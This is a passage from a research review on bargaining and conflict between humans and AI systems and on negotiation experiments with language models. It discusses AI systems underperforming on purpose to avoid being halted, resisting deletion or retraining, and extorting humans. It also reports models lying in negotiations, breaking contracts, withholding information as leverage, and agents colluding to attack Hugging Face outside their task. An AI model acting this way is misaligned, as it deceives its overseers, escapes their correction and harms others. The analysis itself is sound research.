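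An aligned system might avoid the handicap by copying its rivals. Carlsmith discusses this idea, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian can compete exactly as a paperclip maximiser does and use the resources differently at the end. An aligned AI could likewise keep everything now and compensate humans later, although humans would have to survive in the meantime. The strategy fails against the locust-like agents described earlier, which would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy them without destroying it.

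Mohseni's assumption about growth is also open to question. Developers decide which systems to copy, and customers can leave systems that treat them badly. He counts both as penalties, so selection could favour care as long as people can recognise it and are free to choose.

### Could humans and AI go to war anyway?

Mohseni assumes that both sides in a bargain know how strong they are. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems of roughly human ability would know this. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought one. The two sides would also have very different strengths. For example, biological weapons don't harm software. Humans might also be overconfident because they assume that AI will always be a docile tool.

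Overconfidence on both sides can remove the bargaining range. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, humans who think they have an 80% chance of winning and an AI that gives itself a 60% chance will together demand at least 112% of the total.

Goldstein's other main worry is that AI systems may gain power quickly and in sudden jumps, perhaps by helping to improve themselves. Humans couldn't rely on such systems, or on any rising power, to keep terms agreed today. Some compromises would also change the balance of power directly, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

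Mohseni models this problem as a choice humans make between halting AI development, which preserves today's terms, and letting a much stronger system emerge. In one example, he varies how independent that later system would be and how much bargaining power it would have. If the AI doesn't care about humans, they halt development in 65% of cases, even though both sides could gain by continuing on agreed terms. When α, which measures how much the AI cares about humans, is 0.8, they halt in 86% of cases, because a more caring AI offers them a better deal today and they have more to lose. The figure falls to zero only once α exceeds about 0.995. Partial alignment can therefore make this kind of breakdown more common.

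The better tests of AI capability that Goldstein recommends may not solve the problem. If humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to perform badly on purpose. Mohseni shows that both aligned and misaligned systems can have this reason, so a system that hides its abilities isn't necessarily misaligned.

A war between humans and AI systems might also be harder to limit than one between states. Human armies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AI systems their own territory or separating civilian systems from military ones.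 He also recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. His argument is more about similar circumstances and reasoning than similar values, and two sides with nearly the same values could still misjudge each other's strength.

### Rights for AI systems

Goldstein also hopes that trade would make peace more attractive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop this into a legal proposal. Under current law, an AI system is the property of a company that can delete or retrain it at will. The company has a reason to do so even if the system is partly aligned, since a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than one with an overlap of 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. They illustrate the result with these payoffs:

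| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would also fail, because it would benefit AI systems only at human expense, and so AI systems couldn't trust humans to keep respecting it.

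They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would survive to enforce it if either side broke it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine, and an attack would end all future deals.

Suppose trade brings each side an extra 300 points a year. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000 points at once, so it is a mistake for anyone who expects the trade to last more than seven years. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, since it yields 1,000 points rather than 0. In this simple version, trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

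The incentive lasts only while humans have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could be a long time, because even an AI that is better at every task may do best to concentrate on some and leave the rest to humans. Their proposal covers only moderately powerful systems, not any that could reliably overpower humanity. Mohseni adds that the value of human help has to exceed the share that humans need. If an AI is 95% independent, that help is worth at most 5% of its output. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

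### Would a much stronger AI leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports similar rights and is more optimistic about what happens when humans have little left to offer. He argues that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to attack them.

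People destroy the habitats of wild animals that pose no threat. Barnett thinks humans would fare better than those animals because they can negotiate and may be able to enhance their abilities. AI systems might also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each system will eventually be weaker than its successors.

In a reply to Barnett, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that laws work today largely because almost everyone wants to fit in. Police officers and judges mostly follow the rules even when they could profit by breaking them. A society in which nearly every powerful agent obeyed only when doing so served its interests would be much harder to govern.

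Byrnes also objected to relying on Fearon's result that some deal is always better than war. If an AI could profit from releasing a pandemic, humans might agree to pay it not to, but it could return five minutes later and demand more. As AI systems came to lose less from war, they would offer humans worse deals. Eventually they might offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides could still prefer that to war.

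Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger. He expects people could at least have a comfortable retirement. Mohseni agrees that growth makes humans cheaper to satisfy, but points out that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. He also accepts that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from humans would leave them as well off as before. The retirement Barnett describes is therefore secure if AI systems have no use for the land and energy that retired humans use. Otherwise it depends on laws that still bind the AI after humans have lost their leverage, and only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce those laws.

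## How well do language models bargain with each other?

In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, language models, the systems behind chatbots, negotiated over jobs, rents, supplies and road space. They usually reached a deal, but often overlooked one that would have left both sides better off. The bargainers in bargaining theory rarely overlook such deals.

Researchers can measure how well language models bargain because they set the agents' preferences themselves. They typically give each agent a private table of points, so they can calculate what every possible deal would be worth to each side. They then check whether the agents agreed, how close the deal came to the Pareto frontier, and how the agents divided the *surplus*, the value a deal adds beyond what the two sides would have without one. Failing to reach a deal is a form of conflict. A deal short of the frontier avoids conflict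 but wastes value, and a very uneven split may be unfair.

### Missing what both sides want

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 negotiations between pairs of models over a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible deals. The table shows a made-up job offer of this kind, with the points each side gets if an issue goes entirely its way.

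| Issue | Employer's points | Candidate's points | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 40 | 12 | Opposite results |
| Days working from home | 15 | 40 | Opposite results |
| Salary | 25 | 25 | Opposite results |
| Office location | 12 | 18 | The same result |
| Parking | 8 | 5 | Opposite results |

If the two sides meet halfway on every issue, each gets 50 points. Location is a *compatible issue*, meaning that both want the same result. Choosing the office they both prefer raises the employer's score to 56 and the candidate's to 59. If they also trade, so that the employer gets its way on the start date and parking and the candidate on working from home, the employer scores 72.5 and the candidate 70.5.

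The models in the study agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. But only 0.7% of the deals were on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal fell 20.5% short of the highest possible combined score. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to choose the best option on the compatible issue, though neither would have lost anything by choosing it.

The frontier is a strict test when there are thousands of possible deals, so Li and colleagues also compared the models with chance. Each agent should have refused any deal that gave it less than 30% of its maximum score. To find the result expected by chance, the researchers averaged over all the deals that met both agents' minimums. A random deal from this set is on the frontier 1.1% of the time, loses 24.1% of the combined score, and includes the best option on the compatible issue 24.8% of the time. The models therefore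 did slightly better than chance on the combined score and no better on the other two measures.

Dishonesty doesn't explain much of this. Li and colleagues told some pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and let other pairs mislead each other. The honest pairs lost 19.5% of the combined score and the others lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Human negotiators make a similar mistake, often assuming that the other side disagrees with them about everything.

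Li and colleagues don't name the models, describing them only as two families, so it is hard to judge how well the results apply to the strongest systems. The scenarios are also much tidier than real negotiations.

### Projecting one's own interests onto the partner

To find out why the deals were poor, Li and colleagues gave a model the finished transcripts and asked it what each negotiator had wanted. It identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess, and the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time. It did about as well whether they addressed it as an outsider or as one of the negotiators.

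They then tested whether the model was projecting its own interests onto the negotiator it was judging. They showed it the same transcript twice, once with a point table that gave it the same priorities as the negotiator and once with a table that gave it the opposite priorities. The model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their priorities matched and 51.6% when they were opposed. Where the transcript was unclear, the model seems to have assumed that the negotiator shared its preferences.

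Other changes had less effect on accuracy. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed it by 5.3 percentage points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it, although the model predicted that senior negotiators would hold out for slightly more.

Projection could make agents miss the trades that create the most value. An employer who cares most about the start date, and assumes the candidate does too, will expect a hard fight over it and may settle for a compromise, and might never learn that the candidate would gladly give way on the date in return for working from home. Two agents with similar priorities would understand each other better, because their assumptions would happen to be right, but they would also have less to trade.

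However, projection doesn't seem to explain why the model missed compatible issues. It recognised them about equally often whether its own priorities matched the negotiator's (34.1%) or opposed them (35.3%). An agent can know how much someone cares about the office location without knowing which office they want, so even agents with the same priorities could fail to notice that they agree.

Li and colleagues also asked the model what each negotiator believed about the other. Its answers matched the negotiator's stated belief 72.5% of the time, though those beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the models follow the conversation much better than the preferences behind it. But a single model answered all these questions, so it was partly predicting its own answers.

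Negotiations in which agents guessed more accurately about the other side ended in only slightly better deals. Agents found the best option on the compatible issue 26.7% of the time in the half with more accurate guesses and 18.8% of the time in the other half, but the loss in combined score was nearly the same (20.0% and 21.3%). Poor understanding of the other side is therefore probably only part of the problem.

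Language models may bargain poorly because they struggle to plan together. In *When Plans Collide* (2026), two agents had to allocate shared resources to their private projects over several rounds. An agent working alone found the best joint plan, but pairs consistently missed it. They told each other too little about what they needed and stuck to early proposals made without that information. Sometimes they agreed on a plan and then didn't carry it out.

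*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses an even simpler task to show how tempting an obvious compromise can be. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A twice as much as B, and the other does the reverse. They get the maximum of 400 points in total if each takes all of its favourite good, but only 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods equally. When two small Llama models negotiated freely over tasks like this, their deals captured about 75% and 76% of the maximum. A fixed format for offers raised the larger model's result to about 83% but hardly helped the smaller one.

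### How the task affects the waste

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a wider range of settings. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, contains 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B.

In these tasks, the price only moves money from one side to the other. The agents create extra value by agreeing on other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of a delivery, so that each side gets what it cares about most. Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. The completed deals captured only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible surplus. Some of this loss may come from agents dealing with the wrong partner, because in markets with several buyers and sellers,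 Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the best one any pair could have made.

This waste is similar to what Li and colleagues found, if both are measured the same way. Their figure of 20.5% is much lower, but it is a share of all the points in a deal, while Liu and colleagues count only the points a deal adds over walking away. In the job example, the best deal is worth 143 points in total. If walking away is worth 30 points to each side, the best deal adds only 83. Losing 20.5% of 143 points means losing about 29, which is 35% of those 83.

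Models waste much less when they have less to discover. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller agreed on the size of a wholesale order and the total payment. The buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller thought the two equally likely. In the main tests, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself:

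- *OpenAI*: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini.
- *Google*: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- *Alibaba*: Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B.

These pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The task helps to explain their success. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, so the order that maximises total profit is the average demand, which the buyer knows. The payment only divides that profit, so the agents had to get only the order quantity right to maximise it.

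Liang and Xu compared the models with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. Agents playing this equilibrium would reach a deal in 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. The agents were told in their prompts that delay reduced the value of a deal. If each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. After subtracting the value lost to delay, the models captured 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. These losses might be small in practice, since language models can exchange several offers in a few seconds.

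### Can models negotiate as well as people?

The strongest evidence that models can find good deals comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used cases from a business school's negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of MBA students captured an average of 87.4% of the possible surplus. GPT-5 negotiating with a copy of itself captured 96.0%, significantly more than the students. Other models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 with 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 75.4%.

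GPT-5 also negotiated directly against students in a different hiring case with seven issues. The students had just finished a semester of negotiation training, including lessons on this type of problem. The students got 53.8% of the surplus on average, but their lead wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 40 negotiations.

This is good evidence that language models can find deals that suit both sides. However, Zhu and colleagues first excluded models that couldn't complete the job negotiation properly, so the evidence applies only to those that could. They also adapted their scenarios from well-known teaching cases, and the models may have read about similar ones in training.

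Zhu and colleagues also improved the weaker models by adding steps in which a model tracked what each side wanted and planned its next move. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 80.0% to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.4% to 86.0%, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. The steps made little difference to GPT-5, which was already doing well.

In a simpler version of this method, AgenticPay agents write down a private estimate of the other side's position before each message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from Qwen3-VL-32B, its score (maximum 100) fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Both results suggest that some models can work out what a partner wants but don't always do so unprompted.

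### Who gets the surplus?

Liu and colleagues also checked how evenly the agents split the surplus. They called a deal fair and efficient if it came close to the frontier and the product of the two sides' shares of the possible surplus was at least 0.20. An equal split of the whole surplus gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the agents capture the whole surplus, each side must get at least about 28% of it to reach 0.20. No model made fair and efficient deals more than 8.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier in 21.2% of its deals but met both conditions in only 8.5% of them.

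Two copies of the same model can also divide the surplus very unevenly. When the models Liang and Xu tested negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With one of the Alibaba models, the buyer got 91%. The two copies had the same abilities and habits, but apparently behaved differently as buyers and sellers.

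The split also changed when the two sides used different models. Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the surplus as a buyer against other companies' models and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, even though it is one of the stronger models overall. A company selling through Qwen3-Max might therefore get a poor price even when the deal wastes none of the joint surplus.

GPT-5 did well at claiming value from people. When students in a study by Zhu and colleagues negotiated with it over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus and the students got 39.7%. The surplus was fixed, so every extra dollar for GPT-5 came from the student. The students were always the sellers, so some of the gap may come from the role rather than from GPT-5's skill.

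Models also lie when they bargain, and Zhu and colleagues found that lying is often more common when only the price is at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23.3% of cases when negotiating over several issues and in 50.4% when bargaining over price alone. A negotiator can easily invent another buyer or an urgent deadline, and the other side has no way to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share.

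### High agreement rates can mislead

A negotiator can get almost any deal accepted by asking for very little. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colours. Players take turns proposing a trade, which the other two can accept or refuse.

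Qian and colleagues compared 216 people, two language models and a program that updated its beliefs about the other players after every trade. All of them played with the same starting chips:

- *The Bayesian program* usually asked for more chips than it gave. Other players often refused, but it still gained the most overall, reaching 74% of the best possible result in the simplest version of the game.
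- *People* often proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, which may have seemed fair even when the chips had very different values.
- *The language models* made offers that others usually accepted but that created little value. Some gave away as many as five chips for one, and many left the model itself worse off.

GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why how often offers are accepted is a poor measure of bargaining skill. The Bayesian program did best even though other players often refused its offers, and it learned something from those refusals about what they wanted.

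Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models against a programmed opponent. In some cases no price would suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. Where a deal was possible, the strongest models nearly always reached one, but they differed in how much surplus they obtained and how well they judged the opponent.

Some models accept deals that leave them worse off. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest model from each company took part in a deal that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, although the prompts told both agents to refuse such offers. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the strongest.

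### When talks break down

The lowest agreement rate among the larger experiments is 69.4% (750 of 1,080 trials), reported in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). Two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small model, divided up road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. Each announced the share it wanted, and they had a deal once the two shares added up to no more than the whole road.

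If the two agents had no deal after five rounds, each group received a share in proportion to its number of vehicles. Each round of delay reduced the value of a share by 10%, so a breakdown gave each group about 66% (0.9⁴) of what it would have received by agreeing to the same division in the first round. Both agents knew the rule and the number of vehicles on each side, so both could have done better by agreeing to this division at once. By Clifton's definition, all 330 breakdowns were costly conflicts, though the loss came from delay rather than fighting.

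Zhou and colleagues looked for exchanges in which one agent dismissed the other's position or pressed it to concede, and the other responded by raising its claim. This happened at least once in every breakdown but in only 2.7% of agreements. These exchanges may not have caused the breakdowns, since agents whose claims keep rising are unlikely to reach a deal, whatever the reason for the rise. Pairs generally agreed more often when at least one agent had instructions to consider both groups than when each agent wanted as much road as possible.

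Other apparent breakdowns are measurement errors. Albayaydh and Zhao used a program to detect agreements in ordinary conversation, and it recorded 27 deals in 30 negotiations between copies of a small Llama model. When they read the other three transcripts, they found that two of the pairs had also agreed. One agent had confirmed the division without using the word "accept", and another had written the word on the wrong line. The real agreement rate was therefore about 97%. The program had measured 90%, and an earlier version of it had measured 70%.

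In a harder task from the same study, three agents reached a deal in only one of 24 attempts. They had six rounds to agree on exactly the same assignment of five jobs, and each knew only its own costs. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the format and the model's limited ability both contributed, but they couldn't check because they kept no transcripts of these talks. This result is a reason to be careful about applying findings from pairs of agents to larger groups.

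### Contracts for an uncertain future

In most of these experiments, the game ends when the agents agree. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens afterwards. In their main scenario, a customer and a caterer write a contract for several weeks of meals. The caterer then has to buy ingredients, which may change in price or spoil, and the customer decides each time whether to pay.

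Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing was uncertain, their contracts were fairly efficient, and some were on the frontier. When prices and supplies varied a lot, the contracts were much worse. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Across all settings, 15.1% of the contracts would leave at least one side worse off than with no contract, even if both sides kept to it.

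A simple program did better. It started with an ambitious target, gradually lowered it as the deadline approached, and accepted any offer that met the current target. Its success shows that good contracts were available even though each side kept some information private.

Part of the problem was that the models didn't plan for things going wrong. A good contract might let the caterer replace a missing dish with another of equal value, or deliver it the following week. The models included no such clauses unless the prompt encouraged them to, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

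Sajja and colleagues separately tested whether models would keep to contracts that the researchers had written. The other party was a program that kept its side of the deal as long as the model did. GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the meals had arrived. As caterers, the three models broke it in between 16% and 42% of games. They broke contracts that were easy to fulfil about as often as harder ones, so difficulty was not the main reason.

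This is a simple case of the commitment problem. The prompt had told the models to maximise their own gains, and the customer gains nothing by making the last payment because the game is about to end. When Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break the contract first or that the two parties would deal with each other again, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A sensible caterer who expected not to receive the last payment would ask for the money in advance or refuse the contract, even if both sides could gain from it.

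### Interests that come from a prompt

In nearly all these experiments, researchers assigned each agent its goals. A model told to bargain for a low rent has no stake in the outcome, and would argue the landlord's case just as readily if prompted to. The experiments therefore test how well models find deals and divide the gains on someone else's behalf. They are much weaker evidence about whether two systems would fight over their own values, such as those acquired in training.

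Prompts also affect how the agents bargain. In Liang and Xu's study, the patience that the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they divided the surplus. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training may matter too, because developers reward chatbots for being agreeable, which could make them concede too early. An agent pursuing its own goals, or one that had learned to win, might break off talks more often than these models do. But it would have a good reason to look for the compatible issues they missed, since it could gain points on each one without conceding anything.

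The same experiments could test more directly whether similar values prevent conflict. In the job example, the employer's ideal deal still gives the candidate 18 of a possible 100 points, all from the office location, so the candidate's value overlap with the employer is 18%. Researchers could raise the overlap by making the compatible issue more important to both sides, and check whether breakdowns became rarer. The job offer leaves little room for improvement, because pairs of models already agree 96% of the time. The talks over road space would be a better test, since nearly a third of them failed.

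## Do more capable or more similar models cooperate better?

A model that can find a good deal won't necessarily help its partner reach one. Some experiments therefore test whether agents help each other at all. The results depend on the goals the agents were given and on whether the agents expect their partners to think as they do.

### When helping costs nothing

The least demanding test of cooperation is one in which agents lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes such a test, with ten copies of the same model working in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request as many pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of any they sent. The prompt told every agent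 to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with the others.

A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task at once. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. The correlation between the models' results and a popular ranking of general ability was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

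A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to share or that they organised their work badly. To distinguish these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table gives results for five of the models, as proportions of what the simple program achieved.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
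| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When replies were automatic, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could do the work. Its score stayed low when requests were automatic and it had to decide whether to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over its requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to agents that withheld or delayed information, but o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks it could complete, compared with 95% when nothing was automated. Failing to submit finished work isn't uncooperative, so the large number of automatic requests may have overloaded it.

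The agents' private notes are better evidence that o3 held back on purpose. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a figure "a great bargaining chip". This compares with 0.1% of notes for o3-mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Such notes may not reveal the real cause of a decision, but they fit o3's behaviour.

All ten agents were copies of one model with the same stated goal, so differences in model or stated goal can't explain o3's failure. The prompt also showed each agent its own revenue, which sending information did not increase. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled. Spelling out the best strategy in three steps doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' revenue helped o3-mini but made Claude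 Sonnet 4 do worse. Simple changes like these wouldn't have worked so well if the agents had been strongly committed to opposing goals.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (ICML 2026) tested models that are already old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* covers 18 newer ones and scores each model only on tasks it can solve alone. The strongest models generally made the best teammates. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 77 out of 100, while gpt-oss-120b scored 19. However, models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points, and more reasoning effort added at most 5.7 points.

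Capable models did much worse when a teammate demanded a particular split and threatened to leave. A model scored 1 for reaching the best joint deal, 0.5 for standing firm without reaching it and 0 for giving in. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.08, so it must have given in more than four times out of five. Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the weakest models overall, averaged 0.53, though much of that may have come from standing firm without reaching the best deal. Giving in avoids a breakdown, but it can waste value and reward the teammate for making threats.

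Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The independent evaluator METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

### When helping has a cost

In a *social dilemma*, each agent does better by being selfish, but all of them do better if nobody is selfish than if everyone is. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points.

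| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The incentives are the same as in Salib and Goldstein's example of humans and AI systems deciding whether to attack each other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested models on this game and three others:

- *Public goods game*: three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
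- *Traveller's dilemma*: two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- *Trust game*: one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

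GPT-4o was making a mistake by the standard in its prompt. The newer models followed their selfish instructions more accurately, which left everyone worse off. Their defection is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave if they cared about each other's results.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay even for selfish players:

- *Contracts*: the players agree on payments in advance. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3.
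- *Mediation*: a mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it. It can cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, so a player never loses by delegating.
- *Repetition*: after each round, there is an 80% chance that the same players meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation is then worth 10 points on average. Defecting at once is worth only 7 if the other player responds by defecting in every later round.
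- *Reputation*: partners change every round, but players can see what a new partner did before.

In the next table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points become more common.

| Mechanism | Points when all six models are equally common | Points after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
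| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, rational players could either sustain full cooperation or get stuck in universal defection under any of these mechanisms, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best. Reputation worked badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information about a partner's past made the results worse.

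The mechanisms reversed the effect of capability. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without them, but under mediation it often failed to delegate to the mediator and got only 24%, compared with about 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini. Most models' stated reason for cooperating was that it maximised their own points. Greater capability seems to help agents act in their own interest, whether that means cooperating or defecting.

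Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it removed models that kept defecting or failed to use it. The experiment guaranteed that players would keep their contracts, though, and powerful agents may have nobody to enforce theirs. Repetition is encouraging because it reached 99% without binding promises.

### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

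Similar agents may have another reason to cooperate. If you play the prisoner's dilemma against someone who always makes the same decision as you, you each get 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so cooperating looks better even if you care only about yourself.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would give you the most reason to expect a good outcome. It can favour cooperating, because your cooperation is evidence that a similar player will cooperate too. *Causal decision theory* counts only what your action brings about, and it recommends defecting because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

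In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models reason about this. They told each model that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and asked for ten decisions at each level.

Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to always defecting as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

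Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2 × similarity and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50% similarity. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. In that case, defecting is worth 3 − 2 × similarity, so cooperation is better only above 75%. These different assumptions may help explain why the models switched at different levels.

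At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did this second calculation, got 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. At 100%, it reasoned that both players would see that defecting was always better, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. So two agents can know that they think alike and still defect, because each expects the other to follow the same argument for defecting.

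More capable models may be more likely to accept the case for cooperation. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic evaluations in which more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. In their own tests, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash switch more sharply at 50%, in line with the first calculation.

The effect depends heavily on the setting. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Cooperation was also rarer in the three-player public goods game. If each of the other two players independently has a 50% chance of following your decision, both will follow it only a quarter of the time.

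### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues formalised this reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a *similarity equilibrium*, all players use the same strategy, and none expects to gain by changing it if each other player would make the same change with probability b, called the similarity.

If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, all players must be using the common strategy that gives them the highest payoff. For values in between, with n players who are all equally similar,

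payoff in equilibrium ≥ payoff from the best common strategy − R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

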